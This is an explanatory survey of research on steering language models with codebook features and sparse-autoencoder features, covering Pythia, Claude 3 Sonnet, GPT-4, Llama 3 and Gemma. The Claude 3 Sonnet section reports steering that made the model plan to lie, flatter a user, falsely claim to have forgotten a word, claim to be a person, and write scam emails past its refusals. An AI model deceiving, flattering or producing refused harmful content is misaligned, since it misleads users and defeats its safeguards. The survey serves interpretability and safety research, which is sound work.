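The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. The other term is the mean squared error between the chosen codes' sum and the activation it replaces, with $\lambda$ set to 1. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the codes often grew during training and made it unstable. This term limits their size. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that this term adjusts only the codes, not the activation. Tamkin and colleagues found that this was important for preserving the model's abilities.

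Neural networks learn by following derivatives, but the choice of the top *k* codes has no useful derivative, because it stays the same as the input changes slightly and then switches abruptly. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient for earlier layers as if the codebook had passed its input along unchanged. Only the codes selected on that run receive updates.

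Retraining the whole model is essential. When Tamkin and colleagues did this with a 24-layer model that had codebooks on its attention heads, next-token accuracy was about 46%. Accuracy fell to 31% when they froze the model and trained only the codebooks, and to 28% when they trained those codebooks on reconstruction alone. This last version is the closest to an SAE, although it had a bottleneck at every layer at once.

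Even with retraining, the codebooks made the model worse. The 24-layer model is Pythia 410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, which Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Without codebooks, it reached a loss of 2.41 and predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly. With codebooks on every attention head and *k* = 8, the loss was 2.74 and the accuracy 46.7%. Adding the codebooks therefore reduced performance about as much as switching to a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, which had a loss of 2.72 and an accuracy of 46.8% after fine-tuning on the same articles. Raising *k* to 64 recovered nearly half the lost accuracy. Codebooks on the MLP blocks lowered performance more (42.5% accuracy at *k* = 100), unless the researchers split each block's output into 16 pieces and gave each piece its own codebook.

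The one-layer model's accuracy fell less, from 59.3% to 57.9%. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned this model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model.

Comparing each activation with thousands of codes also slows text generation. The 410M model generated text 69% more slowly with codebooks, or about 52% with a fast search method.

### Swapping states in a small machine

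Tamkin and colleagues designed a language with a known hidden structure so that they could check the codes against it. The language comes from an imaginary machine with 100 numbered states, which can move from each state to any of 10 others with equal probability. A path through states 18, 00 and 39 becomes the text "180039", with one digit per token. A four-layer transformer received only the digits, so it had to infer the machine's state to predict which digits could come next.

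The examined version of the model had codebooks on all attention heads and MLP blocks, with *k* = 1. In the last three MLP layers, at 50%, 75% and 100% depth, some codes switched on at the second digit of one particular state. For example, one code in the third layer was active on the 0 of state 40. Other codes responded to a state together with the first digit of the next one. The state machine allows 686 such combinations, but each MLP layer has only 128 neurons, so no layer could have given each combination its own neuron.

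Tamkin and colleagues then used each state code as a detector for its state. Precision is the proportion of a detector's activations that are correct, and recall is the proportion of real cases it detects. For each code, they searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. Average precision was 97.1% for the codes and 70.5% for the best neurons. The 128 neurons were enough to give each of the 100 states its own neuron, but the model evidently had not arranged them that way.

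Codes became less specific in the later layers, where several states often activated the same code. These states mostly had similar continuations, so the researchers suspect that the layers were moving from identifying the state to predicting the next digit. The last MLP layer used only 247 codes, too few to give each combination its own.

To test whether the codes control the model's predictions as well as detect its states, the researchers replaced the active code with the code for a different state while the model was running. They let the remaining computation finish, then compared the resulting prediction with the one the new state would normally produce. Across 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction most of the way to the new state's. With the more specific state-plus-digit codes, the two predictions became almost identical.

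Swapping the code in only one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, as did swapping the codes in all the attention layers. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that several MLP layers jointly hold the information. A single edit may fail because the other layers still write codes for the old state to the residual stream and can still read the original digits. Work on larger models has found other concepts spread across layers in this way.

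Some of this control comes from the design, because with *k* = 1 a swap replaces the component's entire output at that token. The *k* = 1 model was also the weakest of the codebook models trained on the task. Only 64% of the moves it generated were ones the machine allows, compared with 97% for the same transformer without codebooks. At *k* = 128 the figure was 96%, but the reported swaps come from the *k* = 1 model.

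### Steering the topic of a text

Tamkin and colleagues searched the two language models for codes that track a passage's topic. They kept codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, then read examples and selected the codes that recurred in other passages on the same topic. The steering experiments used models with *k* = 8 and codebooks only on the attention heads.

The researchers switched on the topic's codes at every token of a short prompt and every token the model generated afterwards. In the milder edit, each topic code replaced the active code least similar to the activation. In the stronger edit, eight copies of a single topic code replaced all eight active codes in the head. The table shows the percentage of the 24-layer model's generated texts that mentioned the topic.

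| Topic | No steering | Topic codes replace the weakest codes | Topic code replaces all codes | Heads edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% | 4 |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% | 8 |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% | 5 |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% | 11 |

Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the number of texts about football rose from 3 to 19 and then to 38. The milder edit was still substantial for video games, because the 18 codes were in only 4 heads, so it replaced four or five of the eight active codes in an average head.

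The milder edit was enough to steer the one-layer TinyStories model. It raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%, of flowers from 0% to 90%, and of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The conference version, *Codebook Features* (2024), shows that codes can also steer the gender of pronouns.

The model often brought in the topic well after the prompt, where it suited the sentence. With the video-game codes switched on, it continued "The war was fought" with a text about the second game in a series to feature one-on-one battles. With the song codes on, it continued "The team won" with a Grammy Award for a gospel album. Other outputs made little sense. One TinyStories text, written with the codes for playground slides on, opens with a big cake that wanted to escape and explore the world.

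This strangeness does not affect the scores, because the scorer only checked for certain words. A model that repeated "football" endlessly would have scored 100%. Any text containing "game" counted as being about video games, so a report of a football match could pass. The football list included "player", "league" and "goal", which suit many other sports. The same check applied to the unsteered texts, so the large increases are real increases in topic words. But Tamkin and colleagues did not measure whether the steered texts stayed coherent or on topic.

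### Where the topic codes were

These experiments provide very little evidence about whether middle layers are the best place to edit. Tamkin and colleagues give the number of topic codes for each subject but not which layers they were in. The 24-layer model has 384 attention heads, and the stronger football edit changed 8. Those heads could all be in one layer or spread across eight layers throughout the model.

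The paper's appendix gives a few examples of where other codes are in the same model. A code for names beginning with B is at 8% depth. Codes for years in the 2000s and for words of evaluation, such as "successfully" and "excellent", are both at 21%. A code for months is at 33%, and one for units of area is at 42%. Only the codes for months and units of area are in the middle third, and neither is more abstract than the evaluation code, which is in an earlier layer.

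The TinyStories model has no middle layer, yet its topics were at least as easy to steer. Steering a topic therefore does not require a stack of later layers to process the edit, at least when the texts are simple and the test is whether a word appears. The experiments also did not compare the effects of switching on the football codes only in early heads, only in middle heads, and only in late heads.

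Tamkin and colleagues say one advantage is that the user does not have to choose a layer. With a codebook on every head, the user can see where the codes for a topic activate and make the edit there. They also warn against saying that a layer stores a given concept. In the state machine, the same MLP layer could hold different information at the first and second digits of a state.

### How codes differ from SAE features

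Codebook training changes the model, so what researchers learn from the codes about the retrained Pythia may not hold for the original. A company that wanted to steer an existing model this way would have to retrain it and accept the loss in quality. But there is no reconstruction error to add back after an edit, because the retrained model has learned to work directly with the sum of codes.

The on-or-off design reflects a different view of features from that of SAEs, which treat each feature as a direction. Tamkin and colleagues point out that one direction can hold several features. Suppose a network applies softmax to three scores, *x*, 2*x* − 1 and 5*x* − 7, where *x* is a feature's activation. The first score is largest when *x* is below 1, the second between 1 and 2, and the third above 2, so later layers could treat low, medium and high values as unrelated signals. Turning up such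 a feature would change its meaning. A code avoids this ambiguity because it has only one strength.

Codebook features also don't need their steering strength tuned, because each code keeps the length it had when the model was trained with it. By contrast, in steering examples from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, needed precise tuning and otherwise made the model repeat tokens.

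But steering strength still varies in the topic experiments, which replace either one code or all eight. For football, replacing all eight instead of one doubled the success rate. It also produces eight copies of the same code, which never happens in training because the top-*k* rule never picks a code twice. In that respect, it resembles clamping an SAE feature well above its normal range.

Fixed codes have weaknesses too. A code is either on or off, so a single code can't represent how strong a feeling is. The model could use several codes for different degrees of a feeling, or activate more of them at nearby tokens, but a researcher would then have to find the whole set. One code can also stand for several things, as the shared state codes did.

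Stanford AI Lab's project page, *codebook features*, reports that many codes in the 24-layer model look uninterpretable at a glance. Those that made sense detected simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. However, the researchers chose the patterns to match codes that already looked interpretable, which they admit may slightly favour the codes. Codes also sometimes activate on a word next to the relevant one. A code for fighting could respond to "the" but not to the "quarrel" beside it, perhaps because attention can fetch the information from a neighbouring token.

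### Later work with discrete codes

Few researchers have adopted codebooks for steering. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) gives some likely reasons: the method substantially changes the standard architecture, slows the model down and does not fit existing software well. It also criticises the evidence for interpretability as mainly qualitative, which is fair for the language models but less so for the state machine.

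The most direct reuse of codebook features is to remove knowledge from a model. In *CodeUnlearn*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) argue that putting a codebook on every attention head makes it hard to trace which one is responsible for a topic. They instead use a single codebook, placed after an attention block's output has joined the residual stream, so that information cannot bypass it through the stream. To find a topic's codes, they compare how often each code is active in texts about the topic and in copies where unrelated words replace the topic words. They then delete every code that is more frequent in the originals at a significance level of 0.05. Because this test is applied to every code, it will also catch some unrelated ones by chance. They report that, on English-to-French translation, the model got much worse on the chosen topic and kept its performance on unrelated text.

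Other projects use codebooks differently. In *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026), the model chooses one code, a learned steering vector, for each stretch of text. That vector is multiplied by a fixed scale and added at a single chosen layer. *REAL* (2025) trains codebooks on the outputs of individual attention heads to work out which heads to steer. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses codes only to interpret models. It reports that sentences with the same label shared 2.1 to 7.6 times as many codes as sentences with different labels but similar vocabulary.

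Discrete codes are not necessarily meaningful, either. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) tested agents in Crafter, a simulated survival game, and found that their codes were inconsistent and not guaranteed to be unique. Those agents are very different from language models, but the result is a reason to check codes by intervening on them, as Tamkin and colleagues did.

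*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) trains the nearest thing to a scaled-up codebook model, the ParityTransformer, at 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The model has a sparse bottleneck before every MLP block. To avoid storing and loading a large codebook for every layer, it computes each feature's direction from the feature's index. The first *d* features, where *d* is the width of the stream, use the stream's own coordinates. For the rest, each coordinate is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, and the sign depends on whether a particular subset of the index's binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. Any two directions have an inner product of at most $2/\sqrt{d} + 1/d$, or about 0.045 in the larger model, so they interfere very little.

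Because these directions are fixed in advance, the model must learn which concept to assign to each. Mack and colleagues report that its features steer more effectively than those of an SAE trained on an ordinary transformer of similar quality. They estimate that training the larger model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary one that performs equally well.

The ParityTransformer's features have graded strengths and can be negative, so it does not show whether on-or-off codes are better for steering. Positive and negative activations of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, the ambiguity that Tamkin and colleagues had warned about. Mack and colleagues address this ambiguity by counting each sign as a separate feature. Nobody seems to have repeated the topic experiments with on-or-off codes in a model larger than Pythia 410M.

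## What did steering with middle-layer features show in Claude 3 Sonnet?

The codebook experiments used small models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published steering experiments with SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized public model. Eight months earlier, Anthropic's interpretability team had found readable features in a one-layer model, but it was unclear whether the method would work at commercial scale. Templeton and colleagues reported millions of features in Sonnet, and turning some of them up or down changed the model's replies in ways that matched the features' labels. However, they described individual cases of steering and did not report how often it worked.

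### The choice of layer

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, for three reasons. The stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP block, so training takes less compute. It should also suffer less from cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers, because the stream contains the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Finally, they expected the middle of the model to hold interesting, abstract features, based on earlier work that included an eight-layer model.

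Of the reasons for using the middle-layer residual stream, only the expectation of finding abstract features there supports choosing the middle. The residual stream is equally wide at every layer, so compute is no reason to prefer the middle. Cross-layer superposition, if anything, favours a later layer, where the stream includes contributions from more of the model. The choice of 50% depth therefore rested on an expectation that the paper could not test, because all its dictionaries were trained on the same layer.

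### Three dictionaries

The dictionaries differed in size. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the middle one but has only about four times as many live features. Some of the "dead" features may represent things too rare to appear in the sample. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average.

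Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. The smallest had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The features a researcher finds for "San Francisco" therefore depend on which dictionary they use.

The training text contained no images or chat transcripts, yet many features also responded to pictures of the things they represented, and the steering experiments worked in chat. This is good evidence that these features do more than detect particular words.

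### Checking what a feature responds to

Templeton and colleagues first chose four features with simple labels: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations from 0 to 3 on how well the label fitted the text. A 1 meant that the label was only vaguely related to the text or fitted a distant part of it. A 2 meant that the label was loosely related to the highlighted words or fitted something near them.

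The researchers picked these features for their simplicity, so the high scores of their strongest activations are weak evidence of how specific the rest of the dictionary is. They therefore used the same scale to score randomly chosen features and random neurons from the preceding layer. The features were significantly more specific than the neurons on average.

These scores show whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Showing that the feature is active whenever the concept is present is harder, because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, the researchers used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language tested.

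A more abstract feature activated on a misspelt variable name in a short Python program and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on a request to repeat a message −1 times, neither of which involves a typo. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect many other features represent errors too.

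### Turning features up and down

The labels were based on texts in which the features were active, but most of the steering experiments used prompts in which they were inactive. When a label correctly predicts the effect of steering, this is therefore evidence that it applies beyond the kind of text it was based on. The table shows some of the published cases, with steering strengths given as multiples of each feature's highest observed activation.

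| Feature | Strength | Prompt | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | A question about the model's physical form | It claims to be the bridge |
| Code error | 3 | Correct code | It makes up an error message |
| Code error | −5 | Code with a misspelt variable | It gives the result the correct code would have produced |
| Addition | 5 | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | It answers 3 and explains that the function adds |
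| Unsafe code | 5 | A program that copies a string | It reserves one byte too few and never frees the memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | A user claims to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" | It calls the user a genius instead of correcting the claim |
| Secrecy | 5 | A task with a scratchpad for reasoning | It plans to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | A request for an email asking for money | It writes a scam it would normally refuse to write |
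| AI assistant | −2 | "Who are you?" | It claims to be a person |

In the bridge case, the edit may simply make words about the bridge more likely. The addition case is harder to explain this way, because making words such as "sum" more likely would not by itself produce the number 3. Later layers therefore seem to have used the edited feature to work out the answer.

The result of steering the code-error feature negatively is less clear. If the edit suppresses the error message, the correct code's output may simply be the next most likely continuation. But when the researchers ended the prompt with a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the mistake. This depended on the details of the prompt, but the researchers thought it still pointed to a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs.

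Most of these strengths are far outside the normal range. At a token where the bridge feature is inactive, clamping it to 10 times its maximum adds a vector ten times as long as its largest contribution anywhere in the training text. Negative values never occur naturally because the encoder cannot produce them. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results usually required such extreme values, perhaps because a concept normally activates several related features and the researchers changed only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

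Strong steering did not always suppress the model's other tendencies. Setting a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation made the model alternate between writing racist text and condemning itself for it.

### Making a dishonest reply honest

One experiment used steering to correct a false statement. When the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, it claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its context. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also worked.

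It is not obvious from the label "internal conflict" that steering with this feature would produce an honest answer, since a person in a dilemma may still lie. Templeton and colleagues see the case as showing an advantage of dictionaries, because they might not have thought to look for this feature in advance. But the experiment used one simple prompt that reliably made the model say something untrue, so it does not show how well the edit would prevent other kinds of deception.

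Templeton and colleagues caution that a model that represents deception may need that concept only to understand a story about a liar. They also say that their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety. The scam-email result revealed little new danger because, as Anthropic pointed out in its public summary, anyone with access to a model's weights already has much simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

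### Turning features off

Clamping a feature to zero is a better test of what it does in normal use because it does not push the model to an extreme. The researchers gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They clamped each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how far the score for "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

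As a check, the researchers changed the sentence so that the correct completion was the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects on the answer, "Boston", but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model uses each feature for a particular step.

How strongly a feature activated was a poor guide to its importance. In the Sacramento example, the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. Across this prompt and one about a man who wants to be alone, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of turning it off was 0.12. The correlation rose to about 0.81 when the activation was multiplied by the rate at which the answer's score changes along the feature's decoder direction, an estimate that takes less compute than turning each feature off.

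Templeton and colleagues call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features represented only the input or the upcoming output, with no interesting step between them. They suspect the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer. In preliminary work, they found steps in other computations using dictionaries from earlier and later layers. Researchers are therefore unlikely to find everything they might want to edit in a single middle layer.

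### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week as the paper, Anthropic turned up the bridge feature in a version of Sonnet and made it available on its website for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives some typical replies. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a piece also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the developer Simon Willison reports asking it to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

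Anthropic stressed that it had neither added an instruction to the prompt nor trained the model further, and called the edit "a precise, surgical change". The edit was precise in that it changed a single feature, but its effects on behaviour were much broader, with the bridge coming up in answers to most questions, including ones where it was irrelevant.

Members of the public could type whatever they liked into the demonstration, which showed that the effect did not depend on a few carefully chosen prompts, a possible objection to the paper. But Anthropic chose the feature, and a bridge is easy to recognise in a reply, so success with this feature is little evidence of how often steering would work for a subtler concept.

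### Measurements and chosen examples

The paper's best measurements concern what features respond to. The comparisons with neurons used random samples, so they describe the dictionary as a whole.

Templeton and colleagues selected their steering examples by looking for interesting features and adjusting the strength for each one. The examples show that steering with a single middle-layer feature can work in a large model, but not that it usually does. Estimating a success rate would require picking features at random, fixing the strength and prompts in advance, and counting how many replies changed as the features' labels predicted. Anthropic later measured the effects of steering more systematically in a study of social bias.

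A small comparison with another method has the same problem. For each of seven cases in which a feature had steered the model successfully, the researchers built an alternative steering vector by taking the average activations on one or two texts that showed the concept and subtracting the average on texts that did not. After they tuned the strengths by hand, the alternative worked about as well in two cases (gender bias and agreement) and failed to steer usefully in five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors.

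This comparison could not have favored the alternative vectors, because Templeton and colleagues had selected cases in which the features worked. The alternative vectors also came from very few texts. They acknowledge that, with more examples, other methods might match or outperform features. They think a dictionary is mainly valuable because it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

### Missing features

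A researcher can steer with a concept's feature only if the dictionary contains one. To test the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues looked for a feature for each London borough. They gave the model a prompt naming the borough, took the five most active features on the last token and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to that borough. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them. They may have missed a few features by checking only five per borough, but probably not enough to account for the remaining 40%.

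Rare concepts were the most likely to lack a feature of their own. The researchers checked 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have the same chance.

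A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. But a researcher would have to find and edit that combination, and turning up either feature alone would also affect other places.

Templeton and colleagues think the middle layer alone probably has orders of magnitude more features than they found. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

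There is also no correct list of features to compare a dictionary with. SAE training optimizes for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but the researchers want a faithful account of the concepts the model uses. They had no principled way to decide how much reconstruction to give up for sparsity, or to tell whether they had chosen well. Successful steering is some evidence that a feature matters to the model, but it does not show that the dictionary divides the model's concepts correctly.

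### Dictionaries for GPT-4 and Llama 3

Two weeks after the Sonnet paper, OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted a layer with many features that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They chose one five-sixths of the way through the model, whereas similar reasoning had led Anthropic to Sonnet's middle layer.

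The GPT-4 dictionary had far fewer dead features, at 7%. Each feature's encoder vector started as a copy of its decoder direction, and an extra loss term trained dead features to reconstruct what the live features missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in some of the team's tests.

Even so, the dictionary lost much of what GPT-4 can do. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, it predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. An older measure gives the same dictionary a score of 98.2%, because it compares the damage with that of deleting the residual stream altogether, which harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

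Gao and colleagues reported no steering experiments and left them for future work. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that many of the features were still hard to interpret and there was no good way to check the interpretations. It estimates that fully mapping a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

In September 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire released a steering tool for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the tool's feature dictionary came from layer 19 of the model's 32, about 60% of the way through. Goodfire did not explain this choice. The company withdrew the tool in February 2026.

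All three depths fall between 38% and 92%, the range where the Jacobian lens later showed abstract concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the projects used different models and training methods, and only two tried steering, so their results don't allow a fair comparison of layers.

Unlike Anthropic, Goodfire trained its dictionary on a million chat conversations, which may matter for steering. Dictionaries trained on web text or a mixture of sources also had interesting features, but these seemed less useful for steering a chat model. Goodfire suggests that many influential features activate on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web text does not contain. Anthropic's features had steered a chat model without any such training data, so chat data may help but is not essential.

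Goodfire also kept its edits within a much narrower range, from the feature's highest observed activation down to the negative of that value. When the dictionary contained several near-copies of a feature, turning up one of them usually worked, but preventing a behaviour often required turning down more than one. Even among features that looked very similar, some steered the model reliably while others did little or nothing.

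## Does a feature that detects a concept also produce it?

No one could tell from the labels which of Goodfire's similar-looking features would steer the model, because a label usually describes the text that activates a feature. Which text activates a feature depends on the encoder, whereas steering uses the decoder direction. The usual training loss does not measure how a feature affects the model's output, so a feature can detect a concept accurately and still not produce it when amplified.

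### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured detection and production separately. They took 100 random features from every layer's Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 features, which gave 2,600 features for Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they used the logit lens to find *L*, the list of 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most.

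The input score compares *L* with the words that activate the feature. They collected 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate it and noted the token in each where the activation peaks. If *T* is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction of them that are also in *L*:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned the feature up by 10 times the largest activation of any feature there. They then found the token from *L* that the model ranked highest. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, then

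$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

In practice, the rank hardly affects the output score. A token ranked *r*th cannot have a probability above 1/*r*, so with Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, any token with a probability of at least 1% has a rank factor above 0.999. The output score is therefore, in effect, the rise in probability of one word from the list.

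Few features had both a high input score and a high output score, and most scored near zero on at least one. High input scores occurred mainly in early layers and high output scores mainly in late ones.

Arad and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features whose lists consist of forms of "primary" and forms of "hair", respectively. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When they steered the model with it and had the model continue "She saw a", it generated text about a teacher at medium strength and mostly repeated "school" at high strength, as if the previous word had been "primary". The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At its best strength, the model generated a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At high strength, it repeated "hair".

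The repeated "school" suggests that some detecting features pass the current word's identity to later layers. Turning up a feature for "primary" should then produce whatever usually follows that word. The few features with high scores on both measures behaved similarly. One with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, and one with "missions" at the top produced "statement". Word-frequency data also showed that features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur with their top word. Arad and colleagues therefore suspect that such features are less suitable for steering, even when their output scores are high.

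### Filtering features by their output score

To test whether the output score predicts steering in longer texts, they turned up each feature while the models continued 50 short prompts for up to 20 tokens. They measured generation success, the average number of tokens from *L* in each continuation. It was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features that scored below 0.01 eliminated about 60% of them and raised generation success by about 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

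Among late-layer features alone, the filter raised generation success from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so it does more than select late layers. It also improved results on AxBench, a benchmark for comparing steering methods.

The output score and generation success agree partly because both are measured with the same list of words. A feature that changes behaviour without promoting those words would score low on both. The internal-conflict feature that made Claude 3 Sonnet admit it could not forget a word may be one example. The output score is therefore better suited to finding features for a topic than for a trait such as honesty.

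Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use a selector that needs no word list. They take the *k* most likely next tokens and compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k} \log p_j$$

with and without the feature turned up. They prefer the features that change $C_k$ most in either direction. This shows whether a feature affects the prediction at all, but not whether the effect matches its label.

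A language model then graded steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent. A zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. Average scores in three models were 0.13 to 0.17 without selection, 0.23 to 0.29 with the output score, and 0.29 to 0.40 with the change in $C_k$. By these averages, selecting features by the change in $C_k$ beats the output score by about 30%, although the abstract reports 52.52%. Even 30% may be too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features and kept the best one for each SAE.

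They also tested whether more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs and measured how well a language model could predict, from a description of each feature, which texts would activate it. The rank correlation between this measure and steering performance was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and slightly negative among those with more than 500. These correlations are across whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the most interpretable features *within* an SAE steer best.

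### Estimating the effect with gradients

Running a model on natural text shows how its output varies, but only across the activations that such text produces. An edit can move the activations in a direction they rarely take on their own. Two models could behave identically on every natural text and still respond differently to that edit. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use this argument to prove that activation data alone generally cannot determine even the sign of an edit's effect.

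Anyone with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from its derivatives. If Δ is the edit and *F* is the log-probability of an answer, the estimated effect is

$$\alpha = \operatorname{mean}\left(\Delta \cdot \nabla F\right)$$

averaged over prompts. It takes one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of computation that training uses. Templeton and colleagues had used a similar estimate on Claude 3 Sonnet.

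In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues had ranked features for this task by a statistic based on activations. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability, but zeroing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. The gradient came close to predicting both results, though Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the data.

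Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether zeroing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91% to 97% of the cases where zeroing had any effect. A linear fit between activations and output was right in 17% to 35%. The fit did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token. Many features were inactive there, so it predicted no effect, which counted as wrong.

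The gradient estimates the effect of small edits. When Guo and colleagues turned features up by their maximum activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect correctly for nearly all of them. At five times the maximum, the actual effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half. Many of the published examples from Claude 3 Sonnet used strengths of 5 or 10. For edits like those, a gradient can help choose a feature but not the strength.

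### Two features for "green"

A feature affects the output partly through the later features it activates or suppresses. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic, May 2026) compared two features from a cross-layer transcoder. Both activated on "green" in similar passages of code, and both promoted words for green. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, it still answered "Green" with one feature suppressed but answered "Red" with the other suppressed.

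They then listed the later features that each one connects to most strongly, giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. The feature with no effect on the answer connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software. The other connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one for saying "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter when the prompt asks for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

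To see whether such connections help more generally, Goel and colleagues collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The researchers rescaled the correct feature's rank to run from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

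| Information about each feature | Mean normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted output words | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating text alone, Claude did little better than guessing, partly because the groups deliberately consist of features that look alike. Downstream features helped more than output words, but with only ten groups, moving the right feature from last place to first in one group would change the average by about 0.1, as much as the whole improvement from 0.457 to 0.355. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting.

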